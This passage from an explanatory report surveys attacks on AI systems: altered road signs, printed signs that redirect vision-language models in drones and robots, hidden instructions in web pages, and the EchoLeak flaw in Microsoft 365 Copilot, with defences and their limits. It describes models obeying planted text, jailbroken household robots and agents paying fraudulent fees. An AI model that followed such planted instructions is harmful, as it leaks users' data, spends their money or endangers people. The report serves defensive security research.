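A fifth network combines their findings and classifies the sign as real or fake. Because the evidence is split up, an attacker who gets one aspect right, for instance by projecting onto a smooth wall, still has to get the others right.

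On the team's test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a genuine sign. A single network trained for the same job caught 97.6%. The team added GhostBusters to seven published sign detectors. Phantoms had fooled these detectors between 81% and 99.7% of the time, and adding GhostBusters reduced the average to below 1%.

The absence of false alarms needs careful interpretation, because a car that rejects a real stop sign may drive through it. When a test produces no errors in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test set held 5,108 images, including phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, the system could still reject as many as 3/5,108 of real signs, or roughly one in 1,700, and a large fleet passes that many signs very quickly.

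GhostBusters also covers only signs, and its training phantoms were projections filmed at night. The light network would probably not help much with Weedman's billboard, which was ordinary print, although the context network might have caught it. Keen's stickers are harder to handle, because they were real marks on the road and would pass any test of whether they existed. Keen suggested that a car should recognise when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore it. Because that check depends on where the lane leads, it would work equally well against a road crew's mistake.

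*MobilBye* had suggested adding to each road sign a digitally signed code that a car could verify. Nassi and colleagues also considered depth sensors and a shared database of sign locations. They acknowledged that false satellite-positioning signals could defeat the signature and the database, and that an attacker could get past a depth sensor with a solid fake sign.

### Cars with nobody to take over

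In 2020, McAfee's Steve Povolny thought attackers were unlikely to bother with altered signs "until we have truly autonomous vehicles", and he hoped carmakers would have dealt with such flaws by then (Claims Journal, *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, 2020). Waymo's taxis now carry passengers without a driver. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with a company monitor on board. Once Tesla removes the monitor, its reply to Keen no longer applies, because no driver is there to override the car.

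The makers' defence then depends on their other argument, that several sources of information will check one another. Mobileye told CBS News that autonomous vehicles would use crowdsourced maps as well as sensing. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the phantom attacks "wouldn't have worked on most of the truly autonomous cars out there", because those cars carry lidar. Miller had an interest in the answer, and the Ben-Gurion team did not test such cars.

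His argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since a laser pulse would hit only flat road. It is weaker for a stop sign on a billboard, because the billboard is as solid as a real sign and the car would still have to work out whether the stop sign applied to it. A map of known signs could settle that in most places, but it would not help with a temporary sign at roadworks or the stop sign that swings out from a school bus.

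Tesla, by contrast, has dropped radar, so its camera-only Full Self-Driving cannot check a projected figure against a radar reading. This may matter less than it seems, because the Model X in the 2020 tests had radar and still braked.

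## Printed commands read by robots and drones

The Tesla that stopped for a sign on a billboard had recognised a shape it had learned. A sentence printed on the same billboard would probably have had no effect, because a sign detector has no category for sentences. A robot controlled by a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text together and answers in text, can read the sentence. Developers put these models in robots because the models can reason about situations that their training data did not cover.

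In a typical design, the model receives a camera image with the operator's request and writes a short plan, which ordinary control software turns into movement. The image includes any writing in view, so a stranger's sign can act as an order. This is indirect prompt injection through a camera instead of a web page. Unlike an adversarial patch, the sign makes sense to passers-by and influences the robot through the same meaning they read in it.

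### Signs that redirected cars and drones

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested planted signs on a driving model, two drone systems and a small robotic vehicle. The attacker can only place readable text in front of the camera, and does not touch the vehicle, its software or its video feed. But the attacker knows the developer's instructions to the model and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

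The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Both came out in 2024, so they are well behind the models a developer could choose today. An automated search picked each sign's wording and appearance. The table gives the share of trials, with and without a sign, in which the model made the decision the attacker wanted.

| Setting | Decision the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, without / with sign | InternVL2.5, without / with sign |
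|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking, simulated images | Take a civilian car for a police car | 0% / 92.0% | 14.5% / 92.5% |
| Driving, street photographs | Make a wrong move, such as driving on while people cross | 6.2% / 81.8% | 29.4% / 54.7% |
| Drone landing, simulated images | Choose a crowded roof over an empty one | 0% / 72.8% | 15.5% / 66.4% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | Drive on towards the obstacle | 4.3% / 87.8% | 17.4% / 54.3% |
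| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | Drive on towards the obstacle | 4.3% / 92.5% | 17.4% / 42.1% |

For tracking, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 95.5%, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5%. InternVL2.5 made the driving decision the attacker wanted 29% of the time without the sign, so the sign added only about 25 percentage points.

These rates measure the model's decisions, not the vehicle's movements. Even for the real vehicle, the team scored the decisions the model made from camera photographs and did not count collisions. The closest they came to a complete test was in a flight simulator, where a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof until the team put a sign on the other one, after which it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

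A plain printed command often fails. In two published examples, the car faced a plain sign with an order to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, and the driving model, running on GPT-4o, correctly stopped. Changing only the colours of one of those signs made it proceed. On the landing task, well-chosen words in plain lettering misled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and adjusting the sign's appearance raised this to 72.8%. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even after the team adjusted the sign's appearance.

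GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it could see the danger. In the vehicle test, it mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision, but this one is more consistent with GPT-4o wrongly trusting the sign than with it failing to see the obstacle.

Some of the signs gave false information rather than orders. The tracking attack labelled a civilian car as a police car, and the landing sign described a dangerous roof as safe. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports a related attack on a household robot, in which misleading text in the robot's view led it to pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes.

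Burbano and colleagues also tried an adversarial patch on the landing task, using a third model, LLaVA-V1.6, to which they had full access. A patch that covered most of the landing area succeeded only 10% of the time, and one that filled nearly two thirds of the picture succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model was different, but it suggests that readable text can be the easier way to mislead a system that reasons in language.

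### Reading a note and following it

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed printed text to a ground vehicle's camera and reported success rates of 80% to 98% on six models, all from 2024 or earlier. In their simulations, the rate fell to between 0% and 38% when the text was so small that human volunteers struggled to read it. They counted an attack as successful if a chosen word appeared in the model's answer, which is a much weaker result than making the vehicle move wrongly.

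A model that can read a note will not necessarily follow it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured reading and following separately in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They laid plain printed notes on a real robot's worktable, photographed the scene from above, and asked three models to plan a fruit-sorting task. The robot arm did not carry out the plans. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless greeting as a control, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

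Almost every successful attack left a trace, because the model mentioned the note in its explanation. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model follows it, given that it mentions it)

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. Gemini mentioned the note more often, in 52.1% of trials, but followed it in only 56.4% of those. Qwen had the lowest rates, mentioning the note in 24.2% of trials and following it in 20.7% of those.

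Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed authority succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's request. More detailed requests did not protect the models. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, the overall attack success rate on Gemini rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because a note could then replace the rule.

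### Harmful instructions in simulated homes

The most harm Samarakoon's notes could do was to make a robot put a banana in the wrong basket. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked whether text in a room could make a household robot do something harmful that its model should refuse. Getting a model past its safety training is called a jailbreak, and they call this version an *indirect environmental jailbreak* because the attacker never addresses the robot.

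The team collected 544 scenes from simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and generated 3,957 harmful tasks to suit them, such as damaging objects or invading someone's privacy. They overlaid the text digitally on the camera images, without using a real robot, and another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 21% for Claude 3.5 to 75% for Qwen3-VL, with GPT-4o at 59%. The rates were almost the same whether the text appeared on the floor, a table, a wall or the camera itself.

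Harmful requests typed to Qwen3-VL succeeded 29% of the time, while the same requests displayed in the room succeeded 57% of the time. Safety training may therefore be less effective against harmful requests that arrive as part of a picture.

These rates are not comparable with those for the driving signs, because Li and colleagues define their jailbreak as a case in which the user has given no instruction. The planted text therefore has no legitimate task to compete with. In a separate test with legitimate tasks, they used text meant to stop the robot from doing ordinary chores. The share of chores that GPT-4o planned successfully fell from 53% to 13%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 60% to 14%.

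The team also tested two existing defences, Qwen3Guard and SAP. Qwen3Guard cut the success rate of the unmodified requests from 57% to 18%, and SAP cut it to 37%. When the researchers used text they had refined to get past a model's safeguards, the success rate was 75% without a defence, 52% with Qwen3Guard and 65% with SAP. A defence that works well against unmodified requests may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

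### False facts inside the robot

In some robots, the planning model works from a written description of the scene instead of a picture. Other software produces this description from the camera's view, listing objects, their positions and the result of the last action. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered entries in the description but left the user's request unchanged. The altered entries were false facts rather than commands. For example, an entry might give the wrong position for an object.

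The models were much newer than those in the sign tests. On average across three simulated environments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the attacker's goal in 99% of its plans, but the simulated robot achieved that goal only 46% of the time. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 79% and 46%. Many plans failed because an object was out of reach or an action was impossible at that moment. The percentages cover only tasks that the system could complete without an attack, and in one environment these were as few as a quarter of the tasks.

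In one of the environments, a simulated home, the researchers also wrote the attacker's goals into the description as commands. GPT-5.6-luna adopted about 7% of the goals written as commands, compared with 48% of those written as false facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted 88% of the commands, so newer models do not necessarily resist planted commands.

How this attack is classified depends on the access it needs. It would be environmental manipulation if the attacker mislabelled a box so that the robot's camera software recorded the wrong contents, and direct compromise if the attacker edited the description on its way to the planner. Liu and colleagues do not specify how the false entry is introduced. Their attacker does not alter the physical scene, and they measure success only once the false entry is in place.

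As tested, the attack is closer to direct compromise. The test shows how much damage a false entry could do, but not how likely an outsider is to create one. The same limit applies to the team's demonstration with a real humanoid robot, which left its route and walked towards a computer. The robot sent no camera images to the planner, so the researchers wrote the scene description by hand.

### Why a robot cannot ignore every sign

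The obvious remedy is to stop robots from acting on text they see. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three versions of it:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model, in a separate call, to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

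Covering the text worked every time and did not impair the sorting, but sorting plastic fruit requires no reading. The researchers warn that the same defence could hamper a robot that has to read medicine labels or warehouse shelves. On a road, covering text would hide the signs that a car must follow.

An instruction to turn right may steer a car around a roadblock or off a cliff, and the words alone don't show which. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem "trust boundary confusion" in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. They therefore measured how often a model followed helpful text as well as misleading text.

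A filter that removed all embedded instructions from an image-editing assistant's pictures blocked every misleading instruction, but also every helpful one, such as a copyright notice. A model can also ignore helpful text without a filter. In one comparison, apparently on the same editing task, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text, while GPT-4o followed 8% and 65%, respectively. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that a model rarely follows any text it sees, including signs.

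Chang and colleagues showed the problems this can cause with a real robot arm. A user, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet, asked it to put a toy in a box. The unprotected system, based on GPT-4o, ignored the warning and moved the toy. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork.

Their own defence calls a model three times. The first call lists any text or symbols in view, the second judges whether they are a genuine constraint or a distraction, and the third plans accordingly. Across seven models, in image editing and simulated household tasks, misleading text succeeded 2.46% of the time on average, and most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. The team also recreated the rooftop attack from *CHAI*. The defended drone detected that the sign's claim conflicted with the people standing on the roof, and chose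 the other roof. This was a single demonstration. Burbano and colleagues had tested no defence of their own.

The judge in this arrangement is also a language model, so once the first call has copied out a planted sign, the sign's text can mislead the judge like any other injected text. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt to the judge's reasoning. Three calls in a row also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car.

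Checking who put up a sign would avoid some of this guesswork. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a home, where a device can have a list of everyone allowed to give it orders, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone. They point to videos of self-driving cars struggling to understand road workers directing traffic. A car can't have a list of every road worker in advance, but it still has to follow their directions.

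Designers could also let unverified signs make a robot more cautious but never less. Under that rule, a car would ignore a printed command to drive on while people are crossing, and a robot would still heed the wet-paint warning. The rule would not protect a robot from being stopped, as one was by the artwork.

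## Instructions planted in web pages

Instructions on a web page can reach agents anywhere, and their author can keep them from appearing on a human visitor's screen. A printed sign has to be in front of a robot, where people can usually read it too.

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection in applications that feed outside text to a language model. The risk has grown since then because an agent that follows a planted instruction can click, make payments and send messages, while a chatbot may only give a bad answer.

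A web server's reply to a browser contains more than the browser displays. It begins with *headers*, short lines of technical information, and continues with the page's HTML code. The code may include programmers' comments, descriptions meant for search engines, and text that the page's styling makes invisible. An agent's software converts this reply into input for a language model. Depending on how it does so, some or all of the hidden material enters the model's *context*, the text the model works from, alongside the user's request. The model may then treat a comment in the page's code as part of its task, as the recruiter's assistant did with the hidden line in a CV.

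### How much is already on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of the attack. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and covered 24.8 million *hosts* (roughly, websites). The team reviewed the matches because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. They also ran targeted searches on Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. In all, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions.

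Despite that total, planted instructions were rare in the pages searched. The Common Crawl sample contained 12,075 of them, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, or one in 87,000, and the rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites. But the search would have missed instructions in images, in disguised wording and in most languages other than English, as well as any that a site shows only to AI agents, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

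Most of the instructions were near copies of one another, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues see this as a sign that the practice is becoming routine. But part of the repetition probably comes from within individual hosts, since four of the ten most common templates each appeared on hundreds of pages of a single host.

### Site owners against bots

In the Common Crawl portion, 80.6% of the instructions came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. Strangers therefore rarely planted instructions on other people's sites in this sample, although Common Crawl contains little social media, where strangers post most freely.

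The team sorted the instructions from all three sources by their apparent aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
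| Replace the agent's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two overlap. Much of the disruption targets scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. A site owner who makes a scraper produce random numbers may see this as defense, while the scraper's operator sees it as sabotage. The 157 instructions meant to make the agent run commands are less ambiguous, since some of those commands were meant to delete files or databases.

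About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the reply that browsers never display, most often the headers. Many of the others were hidden in tiny or faint text or behind something else on the page. The team found only 236 that a human visitor could have seen.

Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction. This figure covers only pages that still had one in October 2025, so it leaves out any that owners had removed by then. In January 2026, the team revisited pages with instructions in ordinary HTML elements and found that about a third of those instructions were gone.

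### Why the page's format matters

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 differently worded ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the team checked each answer by hand.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Error, with no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
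| Plain text, with the HTML code stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw reply, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most susceptible, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models.

A page's HTML can show that a line is in a comment or a hidden element, which strongly suggests that the line isn't part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes this clue, so a planted instruction looks like any other sentence. But a simpler format can also omit the instruction. For example, a line in a header reaches the model only if the agent's software passes the headers on.

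The low rates for HTML code and raw replies are partly misleading, because many of these inputs were too long for some models to process. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%. This correction may be too small, since small models were both the most susceptible and the most sensitive to long inputs. The snapshots give a cleaner comparison because they caused few errors, and models still followed less than a third as many instructions in them as in plain text.

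Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials and followed it in 0.6%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the trials show how often a planted line changes a summary, not how often it would make an agent take a harmful action.

### From pranks to payment fraud

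In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl for planted instructions. Its Gemini model sorted the matches before people reviewed them. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted to promote a business, add useful context to AI summaries or keep agents away. One deterrent sent agents to a page that never finishes loading.

The scan also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer. Google judged these attempts crude and found little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many.

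The security company Forcepoint reached a similar view of the attackers' skill in the same month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Templates shared across domains are better evidence of organisation than one site repeating a line on all its pages.

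Zscaler, another security company, published clearer evidence of criminal use in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Paganini (2026) covered on 6 July in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*. Zscaler had found a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its creator had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. The same person or group had ten code repositories leading to similar sites.

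Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four of the models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This count doesn't show how often the attack succeeds against any one model.

The only confirmed victims were Zscaler's own test agents, although the company describes the results as "measurable real-world impact". SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The money may have come from earlier schemes. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made it.

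A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to treat it as the official site. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Having a reliable source for comparison seems to help, but an agent that already had the official address would have less reason to search for it.

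### Attacks designed to succeed

Most instructions found on the web are crude, so they give little idea of how an agent would fare against a capable attacker. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested this on working copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as checking a calendar, and placed persuasive text with a button or link where an ordinary user could write. They combined each task with 35 versions of the text, for a total of 630 tests per model.

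An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked through to a site the attacker controlled. A click alone may do no harm, but it lets the attacker choose what the agent reads next. Korgul and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Rehberger against ChatGPT Operator, a web agent that OpenAI offered at the time. Text planted on the code-sharing site GitHub led the agent to another site, which extracted the user's private data.

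| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average attack success rate was 25%. LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate was low, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by getting little done. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent used up its 35 permitted steps after encountering the planted text. The benchmark doesn't count these runs as successful attacks, but the user still wouldn't get the result they asked for.

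Small changes to the attack greatly affected its success rate. Buttons were more than three times as effective as links, and in a separate experiment, wording that referred to the user's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. The main tests used generic wording, so an attacker who could guess the task may succeed more than 25% of the time.

The attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Those that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with only 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

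### What developers report for newer models

Those six models date from 2025, and the best newer ones resist planted instructions much better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more between the two models than any other area of agent safety.

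No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but by the same 3/n rule that applies to GhostBusters' false alarms, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's strongest model, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September.

In earlier results, these rates varied greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

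In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attempts were evidently not independent, and some situations seem to have been much harder to attack than others. Still, the success rate after a hundred attempts was more than thirteen times the rate for one. An attacker can make repeated attempts through a web page with little extra effort, because each agent that loads the page is another attempt, although usually against a different user.

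In the same comparison, attack rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were as high as 92%. Both models are about a year old, so these rates are a poor guide to the companies' current models.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on the Opus 5 results. In late 2025, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described as a meaningful risk. The Opus 5 results show that the rate can fall a long way, but they don't refute OpenAI's view, because a low measured rate doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

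### Why benchmark and field rates differ

TRAP's average success rate of 25% is about sixteen times the overall rate in Khodayari's trials, where models followed 81 planted instructions out of 5,200. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, but the attackers' effort probably matters too. Most people who plant instructions on their own sites want to spoil a scraper's output, and they often copy a stock sentence. For TRAP, Korgul and colleagues combined persuasion techniques with methods already known to mislead language models.

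Both studies also put a planted instruction in front of the model in every trial. On the web, an agent has to load an affected page first, and only about one page in 124,000 in the Common Crawl sample had such an instruction. An agent that picked pages at random would almost never encounter one, but agents find pages through search results and links, which attackers can influence, as the fake Python library shows. This makes the prevalence figure a weak basis for estimating the risk from an attacker who can draw agents to a page.

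### Training and filtering

Developers can train a model to keep to the user's task when a page contains competing instructions. Opus 5's results suggest that a model's own resistance to such instructions can become strong. But web agents sometimes need to follow instructions they read. A coding assistant reads documentation to carry out the steps in it, and the fake licence fee looked like one of those steps.

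Filters check a page's text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards were less effective against a persistent attacker on Opus 4.6's graphical interface, reducing the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

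Filtering can cause false alarms. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were not planted instructions, and a simple search by Google returned mostly harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection. A filter that blocked every match would stop an agent from reading those articles. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could be a useful warning sign, since about 87% of the instructions they found were hidden. However, ordinary pages also hide text, for instance in menus that open with a click.

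### Separating the plan from the page

A stricter defence keeps the part of the agent that makes decisions from seeing the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such agents normally choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so a planted instruction can influence them at every step.

In the adapted design, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent looks at anything. The program includes branches for possible situations, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A separate vision model then examines the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is. Ordinary software uses this information to choose among the branches. Even if the vision model reads a planted instruction,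 the model can't add a step to the program. Security researchers call this property *control flow integrity*.

The design that provides this guarantee kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, although it improved some smaller models by up to 19%. The planner has to prepare for screens it can't see, so an average program had about 40 branches, roughly half of which went unused in any one run. Plans for simpler agents, which work through a fixed set of software tools, had about four branches. The approach also struggles when the page contains the steps to follow, as software documentation does.

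An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering* and demonstrated it with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. TRAP would count that click as a successful attack. The site still couldn't give the planner new instructions, which limits what the attacker can do next.

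The team considered two checks on the vision model's answers. One compares what the screen shows with the page's underlying code, and the other has a second model confirm the answer. The fake notice showed that the code check is weak, because an attacker can also write misleading code. To attack the second check, the team altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model gave a wrong answer that looked plausible to the second model. This attack resembles an adversarial patch, but in digital form, and it contains no instruction for a filter to find.

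### Asking the user

An agent can also pause for approval before it does anything costly. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that people should approve every financial transaction an agent makes and not give agents unrestricted access to payment methods. Spending limits alone may not be enough. Banker suspects the attackers asked for only a few dollars to stay within typical limits and avoid fraud alerts.

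Zscaler's test agent worked without supervision, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the payments a person would have stopped. Approval also takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the user, and frequent requests may lead people to agree without looking closely. Even a careful user might have approved the $3 fee, because the visible page also presented it as the price of a developer key.

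## Emails, calendar invitations and documents with hidden instructions

An attacker can choose who receives an email, but has to draw agents to a planted web page. Almost anyone can send an email, and some calendars display an invitation before the recipient accepts it. The assistant that reads these messages often also has access to the recipient's files and accounts, so an outsider who can't open those files can try to make the assistant fetch them.

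Office assistants usually answer questions by *retrieval*. Software searches the user's messages and files for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context along with the question. If the search selects passages only by relevance, the context can include both a stranger's email and a confidential contract.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no access to the victim's organisation but can email one of its employees. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that a single email could have exposed the employee's Outlook messages, OneDrive and Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

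The email's hidden instructions first got past a filter meant to catch them. Copilot then followed the instructions while answering a question from the employee, and included confidential details in its answer. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically sent those details to the attacker. Microsoft had safeguards against each of these steps, but Aim found a way past all of them.

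Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't need to open the email or click on anything. SecurityWeek reports in *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the employee did have to ask Copilot about something the email mentioned. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot instead read the email while scanning the inbox in the background. Aim's video supports SecurityWeek's account, since SC Media describes the victim in it sending Copilot a message. If that account is right, the attacker couldn't choose when the attack happened, though this makes little difference for people who use Copilot all day.

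### How Microsoft rated and repaired it

Microsoft handled EchoLeak as a software vulnerability, and the flaw has an entry in the CVE register, a public numbered list of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of ten (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high), according to the record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Both scores are based on an attacker who needs no account and no action by the user. They differ mainly on *scope*, which is whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker do harm beyond it. Only Microsoft rated the flaw as allowing this, which by itself raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. Microsoft also counted a small effect on data integrity, which accounts for the rest of the gap. Microsoft's scope rating seems better, because the danger lay in Copilot's access to other services.

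Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found related problems and finished the repair in May. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the repair took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that its customers were unaffected. Three days after Aim published its findings, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication, so a criminal would have had to discover it independently, and Aim's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a widely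 used product, but it has no known victims.

The CVE record lists EchoLeak under "injection", a broad category that also includes SQL injection. Microsoft could block the routes data took out of Copilot, but for the reasons David C gave, it could not fix the model itself the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

Microsoft called EchoLeak a vulnerability, whereas Mobileye had found none in projected road signs, even though both attacks exploited the normal working of a model. One likely reason is that EchoLeak disclosed private files to a stranger, which security teams already treat as a breach, whatever the cause.

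Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's context. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. Excluding these messages keeps a stranger's email out of the context, but it would also prevent an employee from getting a summary of a customer's emailed complaint.

### Calendar invitations that opened the shutters

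Ben Nassi, who had led the research on phantom road signs, and two colleagues tested three assistants based on Google's Gemini models in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025). The attacker needed only the victim's email address to put instructions in the title of an invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared document. The instructions reached the model when the victim asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week.

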